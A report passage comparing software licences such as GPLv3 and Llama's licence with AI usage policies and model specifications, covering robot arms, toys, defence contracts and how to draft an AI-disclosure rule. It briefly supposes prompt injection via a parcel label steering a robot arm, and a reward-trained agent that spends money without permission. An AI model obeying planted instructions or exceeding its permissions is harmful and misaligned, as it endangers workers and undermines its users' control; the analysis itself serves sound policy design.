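The FSF's later changes partly met the objection about harmless uses. Section 6 lets manufacturers sign software as long as the owner can also install a modified version, so nobody has to judge a signer's motives. The GNU Project's *A Quick Guide to GPLv3* adds that a distributor has to disclose a key only if the owner needs it to modify the GPL software on that device. The FSF also limited the requirement to User Products, which excluded most industrial equipment. But no narrower rule could satisfy developers who thought a software licence should not regulate hardware at all.

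The Linux kernel stayed on GPLv2, so a manufacturer can still sell a locked device that runs Linux. Corbet thinks much of the industry might have abandoned Linux if the kernel had adopted GPLv3. Like AGPLv3's, GPLv3's new rule protected people only where authors chose the licence.

Some locks also protect people from injury. The FSF left implanted medical devices out of the definition because regulators might have good reasons to prevent reckless modifications. A reader of Corbet's article, who had worked on potentially dangerous products, proposed dividing a device into a "safe" part that needs the manufacturer's secret key and an "open" part that does not. The exception for read-only memory allows another solution, in which the cooker's maximum temperature is fixed in memory that even the manufacturer cannot change and the owner can modify everything else.

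### Anthropic's rules for physical actions

Anthropic's usage policy of November 2026 divides devices in almost the opposite way from GPLv3. It covers the warehouse arm and exempts some household devices, because it is meant to prevent injuries, while GPLv3 is meant to let owners change their software. Its requirements for "High-risk Physical Actions" apply when hardware acts on a model's outputs "without human approval" and the hardware, or equipment linked to it, can do any of six things.

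| Category | Examples | Limit in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Move through shared space | Vehicles, drones, mobile robots | People may be present, or the machine is on a road, on a waterway or in airspace |
| Apply force | Arms, presses, lifts, doors | Could injure a person nearby |
| Control hazardous energy or materials | Heating elements, lasers, chemicals | At levels that can cause injury |
| Act on the human body | Drug doses, surgical instruments, implants | No minimum level of harm |
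| Control safety systems | Alarms, emergency shutoffs, locks | Locks and barriers count if they could confine a person |
| Run industrial processes | Plant and process equipment | A fault could injure workers or the public, including through food poisoning |

Anthropic requires three controls. A qualified individual must be able to observe the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes or when it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. The equipment itself, or a controller independent of the model's output, must enforce any operating limits that keep the equipment within safe bounds, such as limits on speed, force or dose.

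These controls replace the review the policy requires for hiring, credit and other high-risk recommendations. A recruiter can read a ranking before acting on it, but nobody can usefully approve every small movement of a machine that makes hundreds an hour.

The requirements do not apply to equipment that the model only monitors, or to plans and commands that a qualified person reviews before the equipment carries them out. They also exempt laboratory automation that handles non-hazardous materials inside enclosed instruments. Household devices are exempt only if the worst possible outcome is discomfort or inconvenience.

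### A warehouse arm

Suppose a warehouse uses Claude to control a robotic arm that packs boxes. A camera photographs the conveyor, Claude chooses a box and a place to put it, and the arm's controller carries out the move. The requirements apply because the arm could strike someone working in the next aisle and nobody approves its moves.

To comply, the warehouse gives a trained supervisor a live view of the arm and a stop button. If the supervisor presses it or the connection fails, the arm stops moving but keeps its grip, because opening the gripper could drop a box on someone. The controller also caps the arm's speed and reach. If hidden instructions on a parcel's label told Claude to swing the arm at full speed, Claude might obey, but the controller would keep the arm within those caps.

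The independent limits are the strongest part of the rule because they work even if the model is wrong about its situation or doesn't follow its instructions. The safe state also makes the policy easier to enforce, because if Anthropic suspends the warehouse's account, the arm loses its connection and should stop without hurting anyone.

But the wording leaves several gaps:

- **Approval.** A manager approves a packing plan of 6,000 moves with one click each evening. The exclusion for reviewed plans requires a qualified person, but the trigger mentions only "human approval". The warehouse could argue that the manager's click keeps the requirements from applying at all, whether or not the manager understands the plan.
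- **Observation.** The supervisor must be able to observe the arm, but the policy does not require anyone to be watching it. Nor does it limit how many arms one person may supervise. Someone responsible for 40 arms could stop any of them and still notice an accident too late.
- **Limits.** The policy specifies how the equipment must enforce "any operating limits", but not which limits it must have. The heading refers to "independent safety limits", so Anthropic presumably expects some, but a warehouse that set none could claim to comply with the literal wording.
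- **Delay.** Claude's reply arrives five seconds late, after a worker has stepped into the arm's path. The connection never failed, so the duty to stop on losing it does not apply.

Claude might instead write a control program for the arm that the warehouse installs without anyone reviewing it. The arm would then act on Claude's output without human approval, perhaps for years. Read literally, the policy requires the arm to stop when it loses its connection to Anthropic, even though the finished program never needed one. The supervisor and the independent limits would still be useful, but a drafter could limit the connection rule to models that control a machine live.

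The rule also covers too much. If the warehouse put the arm in a cage that cuts its power whenever someone opens the door, the rule would probably still require a qualified person who can watch the arm, because it could injure someone if the cage failed. The exclusion for enclosed instruments would not apply, because it covers only laboratories.

Household devices raise the same difficulty. A countertop cooker controlled by Claude can burn someone, so it does not qualify for the household exclusion, and its owner may have to be a "qualified individual" who can watch it and stop it. That requirement is reasonable for an open flame but harder to justify for a robot vacuum cleaner, even though someone could trip over one and break a hip. If "the worst possible outcome" includes every conceivable accident, hardly any moving device qualifies for the exclusion.

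The policy does not divide these duties between the manufacturer and the owner, although both may count as users. Only the manufacturer can build in a safe state, but a person has to be in the kitchen to see the cooker. A clearer rule would assign each duty to the party able to perform it.

### Other providers, toys and on-device models

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 had no comparable list for machines. They prohibited automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including the safety components of products, without human review. This could cover a program that decides when to release a cooker's door lock. But human review suits decisions that can wait, and a door lock may have to respond before anyone has time to review the decision.

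Toys need different rules because they can harm children through speech alone. A toy bear that runs on Claude and only speaks falls into none of Anthropic's six categories. Anthropic instead requires products serving minors to follow separate guidelines and applicable laws. Its rule on disclosing that a chatbot is an AI also applies, and the bear would have to explain this aloud because a four-year-old would not understand a notice on a packaging leaflet. Google's 2025 terms for its Gemini API were stricter, barring developers from using the service in products aimed at people under 18.

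In November 2025, OpenAI suspended the toy company FoloToy for violating its policies. The PIRG Education Fund, a US consumer group, had tested FoloToy's Kumma, a teddy bear that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The bear told testers where to find dangerous household objects and discussed sexual topics. FoloToy temporarily stopped selling the bear.

OpenAI could cut off the model even though the bears were already in people's homes, because the toy depended on a connection to the provider. But OpenAI acted after an outside group had bought the toy and talked to it. A provider sees text from a developer's account and may not know that a small child is speaking to a bear. A manufacturer that loses access can also switch to another model.

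Some models run entirely on the user's device. Apple lets developers build apps around a language model stored on its phones, and in 2025 it published acceptable use requirements for that model. Because the model works without a network connection, Apple cannot rely on monitoring requests to enforce these requirements, but it can remove an app from its store.

### Defence contracts that restrict where a model runs

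A provider can keep its connection to a model by restricting where the customer may run it. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to such a restriction with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a "cloud-only" deployment on classified networks. OpenAI does not supply models for edge devices, which are computers at the point of use, such as those aboard drones.

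This restriction means that requests pass through safety software that OpenAI runs and can update. It also lets OpenAI check for itself whether the department is crossing the company's "red lines", one of which is directing autonomous weapons, and it prevents a weapon that has lost contact with the network from using the model. A usage policy alone has none of these effects, because it prohibits conduct that the provider may be unable to see.

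OpenAI claims that cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons because they "would require edge deployment". That depends on the weapon, since a drone with a reliable radio link could receive its targets from a model in a data centre. Limiting where a model runs is therefore an imperfect substitute for limiting how it is used. The limit on use that OpenAI quotes is also narrow, because it prohibits using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

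The public text also leaves the restriction's legal force uncertain. OpenAI mentions the restriction in its summary and its answers to questions, but not in the contract language it quotes. OpenAI refers to the "cloud deployment surface covered in our contract", which suggests that the full contract addresses the matter. Without seeing that wording, outsiders cannot tell whether moving the model to a drone would breach the contract or only depart from the current plan.

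Documents released under freedom of information law have not settled this. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, on the Pentagon's agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies signed the original agreements, each worth up to $200 million, in July 2025.

One document contained a request for an OpenAI model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI called the document a draft and said it had rejected the phrase. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. If the government's own lawyer was unsure which text applied, the public can place little weight on a summary of that text.

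"Cloud" also does not specify who controls the computers. *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* (Setty, 2026) reported that in May 2026 the department announced deals that let systems from Nvidia, Google, SpaceX and others into its own classified networks. A provider may see nothing on a customer's network unless the contract gives it access. OpenAI says it runs its own safety software and involves staff with security clearance, and these terms matter as much as where the model runs.

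A provider's power to withdraw its model also depends on whether the customer has alternatives. Anthropic refused to change its position on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. Mowshowitz's *A Tale of Three Contracts* noted that Claude was then the only model in use on the Defense Department's classified networks. By September, the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Anthropic could not stop the department from buying another model for uses that Anthropic refused to support.

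### Use restrictions in open-weight licences

A developer that publishes a model's parameters has no connection to the copies other people run. It can still restrict use through a licence, but it has to rely on everyone who redistributes the model to include those restrictions.

The Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) are templates for restricting how people use a model outside the provider's control. One such licence, the CreativeML Open RAIL-M, accompanied the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022. It lets people use, change and redistribute the model but prohibits certain uses, including giving medical advice and making fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights. Anyone who distributes the model or a modified version must include these restrictions as an enforceable term in their own agreement and require their users to comply.

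Unlike GPLv3, the licence treats offering a hosted service as distribution. If Birch hosted an unmodified RAIL model for its hairdressers, it would have to pass the restrictions on to them but would not have to give anyone source code.

Meta's Llama 3.1 licence of July 2024 incorporates an acceptable use policy that licensees must follow. Those who distribute the model, or a product or service containing it, must supply a copy of the licence with any Llama materials and display the words "Built with Llama". But users of a hosted chatbot receive no Llama materials, and the licence does not clearly require the host to include Meta's restrictions in its own terms, so whether those users have agreed to any restrictions may depend on the host.

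The two licences would also differ on the warehouse arm. The RAIL list does not mention machinery, but Meta's policy prohibits uses that risk death or injury, including operating heavy machinery. Meta's policy might therefore rule out the arm even if the warehouse had a supervisor, a safe state and independent speed limits. Anthropic would allow the arm with those controls.

A developer that can't see how its model is being used has to learn of violations from others. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool on an early Llama model. Meta said the use was unauthorised and violated its policy, which prohibited military uses, but it could not switch off the copy. Days later, Meta announced that it would make Llama available to US national security agencies and their contractors, so permission depended on the user as well as the use.

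After discovering a breach, the developer can end the licence, demand that the user delete the model and sue. A lawsuit requires an identifiable defendant and a court with jurisdiction over them. Whether copyright protects model parameters is also unsettled. If it does not, the developer may have to rely on contract, which is weaker against someone who got a copy from a third party and never agreed to the terms.

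The Open RAIL-M licence reserves the licensor's right to restrict prohibited uses remotely, but the licensor cannot do this to a copy on a disconnected computer. The developer has more influence over companies that need something else from it, such as a hosting business that wants early access to the next model or permission to use the developer's trademark. A warehouse that has downloaded the parameters and needs nothing more can keep using the model to run its robot arm after the licence ends, and any speed limit in the arm's own controller will still apply.

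## How licences, policies and specifications change after release

The Free Software Foundation added an installation requirement to GPLv3, but it could not extend that requirement to programs that people had already released under GPLv2, because only a program's copyright holders can change its licence. Anthropic, by contrast, can change its usage policy for every customer at once. OpenAI can replace its specification just as quickly, but doing so does not immediately change how its models behave.

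### "Or any later version"

Richard Stallman expected to revise the GPL when he wrote version 1 in 1989, so he gave programmers a way to approve future versions in advance. A notice at the top of each source file can release a program under, for example, version 2 "or (at your option) any later version". "Your" refers to whoever receives the program. As far as Stallman knew, nobody had done this with a free licence before, he writes in the GNU Project's *For Clarity's Sake, Please Don't Say “Licensed under GNU GPL 2”!*

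Suppose the author of the appointment-booking program used this notice in 2005. When GPLv3 appeared two years later, everyone with a copy could follow either version. A programmer could choose version 3 to merge the program with GPLv3 code, and a manufacturer could choose version 2 to lock the program into a device and avoid the installation duty.

A stricter version therefore does not close a gap in code already public, because anyone who dislikes it can keep the old terms. Writing for the FSF in *Can a license protect against future threats to computer user freedom?*, Siewicz (2024) argues that the "or later" option protects users better against future threats, but acknowledges that nobody has to upgrade. The argument works best when the threat is the loss of a permission. Moen (2001), in *Two GPL Questions*, imagined a change in copyright law or technology that stopped GPLv2 from granting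 some important right. A new version could then restore that right, and everyone would gladly choose it. New duties spread more slowly, through new code. If the author publishes improvements under "version 3 or later", anyone who wants them has to accept version 3.

Even this would not have made the travel company share its hotel search, because AGPLv3 is a separate licence and not a later version of the GPL.

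A looser version would take effect much faster. If the FSF published a version 4 without copyleft, anyone could use it to modify an "or later" program and keep the changes secret. An author who uses the notice is mainly trusting the FSF not to do this. The FSF promises in both GPLv2 and GPLv3 that new versions will be "similar in spirit", and Siewicz suggests lawyers could argue that the permission does not cover a version that breaks this promise. The FSF's by-laws also require 66% of its directors to approve both the start of drafting and final publication.

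### Why the Linux kernel stayed on version 2

Linus Torvalds released Linux under GPLv2 without the "or later" wording, and in September 2000 he added a note to make this explicit. He explained in the announcement, which the Linux news site LWN reproduces, that he had heard talk of a GPLv3 limited to certain "well-behaved" parties and was not sure he would agree with it.

Alan Cox, another kernel developer, pointed to the promise that new versions would be similar in spirit. Jamie Lokier added that nobody could force GPLv3 on Torvalds, who could refuse any contribution he disliked. Torvalds replied that he had chosen the GPL because he wanted the source code to be free and unencumbered "Forever". Refusing contributions would not control what other people did with the code he had written, however. With an "or later" notice, someone could publish an improved kernel under GPLv3 only, and Torvalds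 could not merge the improvements without moving to GPLv3 himself.

When the first draft of GPLv3 appeared in January 2006, Torvalds wrote that he would not convert any of his own code, and called it "insane" to make people hand over their private signing keys. The FSF later narrowed that requirement, but Torvalds could not have moved the kernel to version 3 by himself. Some of its files allow later versions because their authors used the FSF's notice. Any file that does not explicitly allow them is under version 2 only, as Torvalds explained in another message, and the kernel as a whole cannot move to version 3 while such files remain.

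Cox (2004) had suggested a compromise in which contributors would license their code under version 2 or, if Torvalds chose, a later version. They would be trusting a colleague instead of the FSF. GPLv3 has a similar mechanism. According to SPDX's *Legal Team/later-version-clauses*, an author can name a proxy, and if the proxy publicly accepts a new version, everyone is permanently allowed to use that version for the program.

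### Consent and contributor agreements

Without such wording, moving a program to a new licence requires the consent of all its copyright holders. Stallman gives the example of a program released under GPLv3 only, to which 50 people later add code on the same terms. If version 4 appears ten years later, the original author can approve it for the original code but has to find the 50 contributors and get their approval for the rest. Copyright in the United States lasts for 70 years after an author's death, so some of those decisions may fall to heirs. In the Linux kernel mailing list's *GPL V3 and Linux* (2006), one participant doubted that the project could ever get permission from everyone, because several of the kernel's copyright holders were already dead. The project would have to find their heirs or rewrite their code.

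A contributor agreement lets a project's owner change the licence without asking each contributor for permission. Before the project accepts someone's code, the contributor signs a document that either transfers the copyright or lets the owner release the code under other terms. MongoDB could leave the AGPL because it held the rights it needed, whereas Redis originally had a permissive licence, which already let anyone release new versions under stricter terms.

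These agreements make it easier to repair a faulty licence, but also to withdraw the terms that attracted contributors. Because the kernel has thousands of contributors, they cannot easily fix a gap in GPLv2, and no company can buy the right to make the kernel proprietary.

A new licence does not recall copies that people already have, no matter who holds the rights. Under GPLv2, each recipient gets a licence from the original licensor and keeps it as long as they comply with its terms. AWS relied on the same principle when it built on the last Apache-licensed version of Elasticsearch.

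The principle also limits what a project can do if it loses confidence in the FSF. When Stallman resigned from the FSF in 2019, some LWN readers worried about who would control the GPL. Wol (2019), in *Richard Stallman resigns from the FSF*, pointed out that a project needs every past contributor's consent to add a new GPL version but can drop the "or later" option from future releases on its own. Another reader replied that dropping the option would not affect code already published with it.

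### Changing a usage policy on notice

Anthropic's customers agree to a usage policy that may change during their contract. The *Commercial Terms of Service* incorporate the policy and let Anthropic update the terms at any time. An update takes effect 30 days after Anthropic posts it or notifies the customer, or immediately if the update responds to a change in the law. Updates do not apply retroactively.

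Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) stated separately that the policy "may be updated by Anthropic". The current terms drop those words but count the policy as part of the terms, so the 30-day notice period appears to cover it. Anthropic has kept to that period in its last two revisions, giving 31 days' notice in 2025 and 35 in 2026. It also promises to email customers about policy updates.

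Anthropic describes its policy revisions as yearly, but the last two policies each stayed in force for at least 14 months. By contrast, it replaced the policy of 6 June 2024 after 20 days.

#### What a customer can do

Suppose the supermarket chain gets the email about the 2026 policy on 8 October. It then has 35 days to change its recruitment software, which sends standard rejection letters. From 12 November, those letters or another notice must tell applicants that AI helped produce the decision.

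The chain can comply, stop using Claude for hiring, or cancel its contract. The terms let a customer end the contract at any time by giving notice, whereas Anthropic must give 30 days' notice to end it without a reason. The chain can also ask for different terms, which both parties must sign. Large buyers sometimes get them. For example, US government terms from the reseller Carahsoft fix Anthropic's data-processing addendum as it stood when the order began, regardless of later changes. A supermarket may have less bargaining power than the US government.

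The chain cannot keep the 2025 policy by staying on an older Claude model, because the new policy applies whichever model it uses. Arbitration would come too late, because it becomes available only if a dispute remains unresolved 45 days after one party formally raises it, and the new policy would be in force by then. The chain could ask a court for an urgent order, but it would have to explain why a change its contract permits was unlawful.

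A mistake could also be expensive. Under the terms, Anthropic is not liable for a customer's losses if it suspends their access. If a third party sues Anthropic over a use that breached the policy, the customer has to defend Anthropic and pay any award. Each new requirement therefore adds to what the chain might have to pay for.

This applies even to changes that Anthropic calls clarifications. Cornelißen warns product teams that their clients and legal departments can now hold the explicit wording against them.

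#### People who receive no notice

The chain may have bought its recruitment software from a vendor that holds the account with Anthropic. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* records three software agreements that bind each vendor's customers to the "most current version" of Anthropic's commercial terms. Anthropic would email the vendor about a change, but the change might also bind the chain without its knowledge. Job applicants get no notice either, although the disclosure rule exists for their benefit.

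### A new specification and the models already in use

OpenAI dates each version of its *Model Spec* and publishes a changelog, so readers can find out what the text required on a given day. Finding out which version a particular model reflects is harder. When OpenAI published the rewrite of 29 October 2026, the models already in ChatGPT kept their existing training. A new rule affects a model's behaviour only if OpenAI trains the model on it or includes it in the model's instructions. Instructions take effect sooner, but only in conversations that include them.

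OpenAI sees the text's usual lead of up to three months as a balance between recording its models' present faults and describing a distant ideal. It gives four reasons why its models do not fully match the text. The flat-hunting agent could depart from a rule against spending money without permission for any of them:

- **Training has not caught up.** OpenAI added the rule after it trained the model.
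- **Training taught the opposite.** The model earned rewards for finishing tasks, and learned that asking for permission slowed it down.
- **The case is rare.** Nothing in training resembled a landlord who charges a fee to open an email attachment.
- **The model learned the wrong lesson.** The training examples all involved large sums, so it asks before paying £500 but not before paying £5.

Only the first problem goes away when OpenAI trains the next model on the current text. The others can persist for as long as the rule exists. OpenAI mentions deliberative alignment as a partial remedy for the last problem. This method trains a model to reason about written rules before it answers.

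A business may also keep using an older model after a better one appears, because it has tested its product with the old one. If the model is open-weight, people can run it for as long as they like. The developer can amend the specification as easily as a usage policy, but the amendment will not change the copies people already have, which are as hard to recall as published source code.

#### Judging an older model by a newer text

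Suppose the user who wants 10,000 old emails deleted permanently also tells the agent not to suggest archiving them. An agent trained on the October 2025 text might suggest it anyway. A test based on the October 2026 text could mark this as a failure, because the newer text, unlike the older one, lets users set aside the rule on side effects.

Testing an old model against a newer specification can distort comparisons with its successor. For example, the old model might pass 80 of 100 tests based on the specification it was trained on, but only 74 of 100 based on the new one. If its successor passes 86 of the new tests, a chart that uses only those tests shows a 12-point improvement, but 6 of those points come from judging the old model by rules it wasn't trained on. OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its own results but considers it small.

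OpenAI also sometimes changes its specification to match what a model has learned. This is reasonable if the rule was mistaken, but it raises the model's score without changing its behaviour. Testing every model against both the old and new versions would show whether a score rose because the model behaved better or because the rules became easier.

### What carries over from licences

Policy rules triggered by a particular delivery method become outdated, as such licence terms did, but they can be corrected sooner. Sixteen years passed between GPLv2 and GPLv3, and the Linux kernel still uses the older version. Anthropic took 14 months to amend the 2025 disclosure rule so that it no longer depended on who presented the model's output. But the change did not compensate applicants whom the supermarket's pipeline had already rejected without telling them that it used AI.

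The possibility of a fork limits what a licensor can gain by changing its terms, but API customers cannot fork a model because they have no copy of it. They can only move to a competitor, which may have amended its own policy in the same way.

A provider with the power to amend its usage policy may also weaken it quietly. Under an "or any later version" licence clause, people can at least choose the stricter text. But when a provider removes a protection from its usage policy, the old text no longer binds anyone, and the people it protected were usually not party to the contract.

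A reader could have missed a change of this kind in the 2026 revision. Anthropic described most of its updates as clarifications, but Rijo reports that political campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on using Claude for personalised vote targeting. The announcement has a section on elections, so the change was not secret, but someone who read only the opening summary would have got the wrong impression.

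Monitoring the contract alone would not have revealed the policy change. When ConductAtlas captured Anthropic's commercial terms on 21 October, they were still dated 17 June 2025, although Anthropic had already published a new version of the policy they incorporate.

OpenAI argues that published rules constrain change because each change has to be explicit. This works if someone compares the versions. Anthropic links its current policy to the previous one, and outside services keep their own copies. In March 2026, ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) recorded even a trivial edit made between the yearly revisions, in which Anthropic removed a subtitle and changed nothing else.

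ConductAtlas's explanations of policies are less reliable than its copies of them. According to its model-written summary of the October revision, the policy "now explicitly divides requirements into three categories", but it has had that structure since June 2024. To find out whether a protection has been removed, a reader needs to compare the policy texts.

### Anticipating new modes or revising quickly

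The Free Software Foundation (FSF) tried to anticipate new deployment modes by wording AGPLv3's network interaction clause broadly. According to the FSF, some developers of online games already wanted a licence that would keep both the server and the players' software free, and a rule about websites might not have done that.

Internet News' *Linux Developers Reject GPLv3* (2006) reports that Linux kernel developers were extremely reluctant to change GPLv2 except to "correct exposed problems" or counter imminent dangers. They regarded the licence as the basis of an agreement among contributors, and changing it to prevent a problem that might never arise could upset that agreement.

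OpenAI mostly revises its specification as its models and products develop, as it did when it added rules on autonomous agents. It compares the specification to a constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs later rulings to settle the difficult ones. A drafter who waits to write a rule can see how people use a product and what goes wrong, and is less likely to burden harmless uses such as running a modified mail server.

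If a policy is revised only after it fails, somebody has to suffer the first failures, but frequent revision also causes problems. If Anthropic revised its policy every month and gave 35 days' notice each time, its customers would always be preparing for at least one new text while complying with another. OpenAI lists revisability among its aims but does not want its specification to become "an unstable moving target".

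When a developer should write rules for a new deployment mode depends on how long a mistake would last and whether anyone could undo the harm. OpenAI can wait before writing rules about the tone of a new voice product, because an irritating answer does little damage and the next model can improve on it. Anthropic had more reason to require independent speed limits before robotic arms became common, because amending the policy later would not undo an injury such as a crushed hand. A developer about to publish a model's parameters has the strongest reason to plan ahead, because the released copies will keep their original training and licence terms.

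## Drafting a rule and testing it across deployment modes

Drafters who plan ahead have to write for deployment modes that do not exist yet, and there is little independent advice on how to do so. In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that promotes international cooperation on AI safety, published a guide titled *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*. In it, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe that developers around the world have begun to publish model specifications with little outside guidance. They classify specifications, advise on how to write and implement one, and list eight open problems.

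OpenAI has published its criteria for its own rules. A good rule lets a reader write an answer to a realistic prompt that another reader would recognise as clearly following or breaking the rule. OpenAI considers "Be honest" a good value but not a complete decision procedure, so it fails this test. OpenAI also wants drafters to point out where two rules may conflict. For example, its rule against lying refers to the rule on being warm and resolves the conflict by allowing politeness but not white lies that amount to flattery.

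OpenAI's principle that its specification is "an interface, not an implementation" is directly relevant to changes of deployment mode. The specification leaves out details such as internal data formats because they may change while the desired behaviour stays the same. The Affero clause of 2002, by contrast, included an implementation detail by naming HTTP.

*What should go in a model spec?*, a checklist from the research organisation Forethought, recommends judging a rule across likely future settings, weighting each by its probability. In one such setting, a long-running agent deals with many people and models it does not work for. The checklist also warns that an attractive default can rule out useful deployments. For example, a model that always tried to do the most good might take sides, which would make it a poor negotiator or judge.

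### Six steps

The failures of licences, policies and specifications suggest a procedure:

1. State the purpose and whom it protects. GPLv2 promised freedom for all users but gave rights only to people who received copies, so lawyers still disagreed 16 years later about whether network services were a gap.
2. Tie the trigger to an effect on people and not to an interface. Under Anthropic's 2025 text, a rejected job applicant's right to disclosure depended on whether the model had written the letter, an accident that the 2026 trigger removed.
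3. Name the parties by what they do, and give each duty to someone who can perform it. AGPLv3's network duty falls on whoever modifies a program, so on the usual reading a company that only hosts it owes nothing.
4. State what applies in a mode that nobody listed. OpenAI's 2025 message roles included none for other agents, so a landlord's request could gain the user's authority when one agent passed it to another.
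5. Keep examples in a separate list that is easy to update, and make the rule prevail over them. Anthropic's early directory policy included rules about a data-transfer method that the company already planned to abandon.
6. Name the events that force a review. Anthropic's clause on government contracts does not require a new assessment when an agency moves from chat to an agent.

A rule's purpose also helps answer questions its drafter did not foresee. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to describing how a model should behave and to supplying "the system prompt", the standing instructions the model receives. But one model can run in many products, each with its own prompt. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* considers which prompts a developer must supply in light of the description's purpose, which is to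 help the EU's AI Office assess the developer's safeguards.

Legislators have also tied triggers to the wrong thing. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that this threshold ignores the computing a model uses when it runs. One model may need 10²⁶ training operations to reach a capability that another reaches with only 10²⁴ by making many attempts at each answer. The second model falls below the threshold despite having the same capability.

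For the third step, Ansari distinguishes four roles: the developer who trains a model, the deployer who runs it for others, the end user, and anyone who retrains it or builds a harness around it. One company may fill several roles, and a small business may move from one to another by changing a setting. After such a move, a duty on "the developer" may fall on the wrong party, but a duty on "whoever decides which people the agent contacts" still falls on the right one.

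A review date alone would not satisfy the sixth step, because a product can change the day after the review. Useful triggers for another review include giving a model a tool that reaches outsiders, removing the person who reads its output before it takes effect, and moving it to computers the provider cannot monitor. Each change removes something an existing rule may rely on.

### The duty to disclose an AI, in three versions

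This section applies the steps to Anthropic's rule that chatbots and agents must disclose that they are AI. The three wordings below and the five cases that test them were invented for this report. Each wording is meant to let people know they are dealing with an AI in time to decide how to respond.

- Narrow: "A chatbot must tell its user that it is an AI, at the start of each chat session or in the product's interface."
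- Effect-based: "Whoever puts an AI in contact with people must ensure that each person it communicates with learns that it is an AI, in a form that person can perceive, before they reply or act on what it says. Nobody has to tell a person who already knows."
- Very general: "Anyone who uses AI must be open about it with everyone it affects."

The narrow wording turns Anthropic's minimum into the whole duty and leaves out agents. The cases come from the search for a flat:

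- Chat: the flat hunter asks a letting agency's chatbot about the rent.
- Phone call: the flat hunter's agent rings a landlord and speaks in a natural voice.
- Email: the agent writes to a landlord who has never used the product.
- Two agents: the agent messages another landlord's scheduling chatbot, and they agree a time for a viewing.
- Speaking device: an AI intercom at the entrance to the building asks visitors for their names and whom they have come to see.

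| Case | Narrow | Effect-based | Very general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Works | Works | Overreach: covers staff who only check their spelling with AI |
| Phone call | Gap: the landlord sees no interface | Works | Overreach: covers other applicants who lose the viewing slot |
| Email | Gap: the landlord sees no interface | Works | Overreach: covers the same applicants |
| Two agents | Overreach: the chatbot notifies a program | No duty, but a gap if the landlord takes over unnoticed | Overreach: covers a landlord who set up the chatbot himself |
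| Speaking device | Gap: the notice can sit in the building manager's app | Works, with slight overreach for residents | Overreach: covers residents whom the intercom only delays |

The narrow version works in the deployments its drafter had in mind. But the intercom's maker could comply with its wording without informing any visitors, because a notice in the manager's set-up app would be in the product's interface.

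Making a rule more general does not necessarily close its gaps. The very general version covers all five cases but leaves a gap in each, because it sets no deadline or form for being open. A letting agency could be "open" by publishing a web page about its AI tools, which the visitor at the intercom will never read.

The effect-based version handles the call, the email and the intercom because it depends on the recipient, but two difficulties remain. The intercom cannot recognise residents who already know what it is, so in practice it will repeat its notice to them every day. And while the two agents are arranging the viewing, the landlord may take over from the chatbot and type a few replies. The flat hunter's agent is then required to give him a notice but has no way to detect that he has taken over.

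#### Testing the test

The same person wrote both the cases and the wordings, which favours the wording that person prefers. For this kind of problem, *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a security system for agents' tools, recommends scenarios written by independent authors. It also recommends coverage tests, which check that every part of a rule has a case that tests it, and mutation tests, which check whether changing the rule changes the result of any case.

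*ToolGuardian* applies these methods to rules in code, but they also work on prose. Changing "each person" to "at least one person" in the effect-based version leaves all five results the same, because no case has more than one human listener. The set therefore needs a sixth case, in which a receptionist answers the agent's call, hears the notice and passes the phone to the landlord. Under the altered wording, the agent could comply without the landlord ever learning what the notice said.

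#### The revised clause

With these corrections and the six steps, the clause becomes:

- Purpose: people should know that they are dealing with an AI in time to decide how to respond.
- Trigger: an AI communicates with someone who is, or may be, a person.
- Parties: whoever builds the product puts the notice into each first message. Whoever sets the AI to work leaves the notice in place and answers for whom the AI contacts.
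- Conduct: each person learns that it is an AI before replying or acting, in a form they can perceive. People who set up the AI, or who have already had the notice from it, need no other.
- Unlisted modes: if no notice can reach the person in time, a human makes the contact instead.
- Examples, in a separate list: the first sentence of a phone call, the top of an email, a spoken notice from an intercom. A web form that only records a tenant's decision to leave needs no notice.
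- Review: when the product gains a new way to contact people, or when someone complains of having taken the AI for a human.

The words "or may be" cover the case where the landlord takes over from his chatbot. They resemble OpenAI's requirement that a model assume its side effects are real, and they have a similar drawback, since programs will sometimes send notices to other programs. The original exception for "a person who already knows" was too loose, because a developer could claim that everybody now expects an AI. The new exception depends on events that someone can confirm from a record.

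### Rules, standards and incomplete contracts

Lawyers would call parts of this clause a rule and other parts a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes them by when they get their content: a rule gets it before people act, and a standard gets it afterwards, when a court or another adjudicator applies it. "In the first sentence of the call" is a rule, while "in a form they can perceive" is a standard, because someone may have to decide later whether a landlord who speaks little English understood anything from a hurried notice in English.

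A rule takes more work to write than a standard but less work each time someone applies it, so the choice between them depends partly on how often people will apply it. Suppose a provider needs 100 hours to work out how an AI should identify itself on the phone, and each developer would need two hours to work it out alone. If 1,000 developers make phone agents, a standard takes them 2,000 hours in total, while a rule takes the provider 100 hours and the developers only the time to read it. If ten developers make them, the standard takes 20 hours and the rule still takes 100. A provider can therefore begin with a standard when a deployment mode is new and add rules to the list of examples as more people use that mode.

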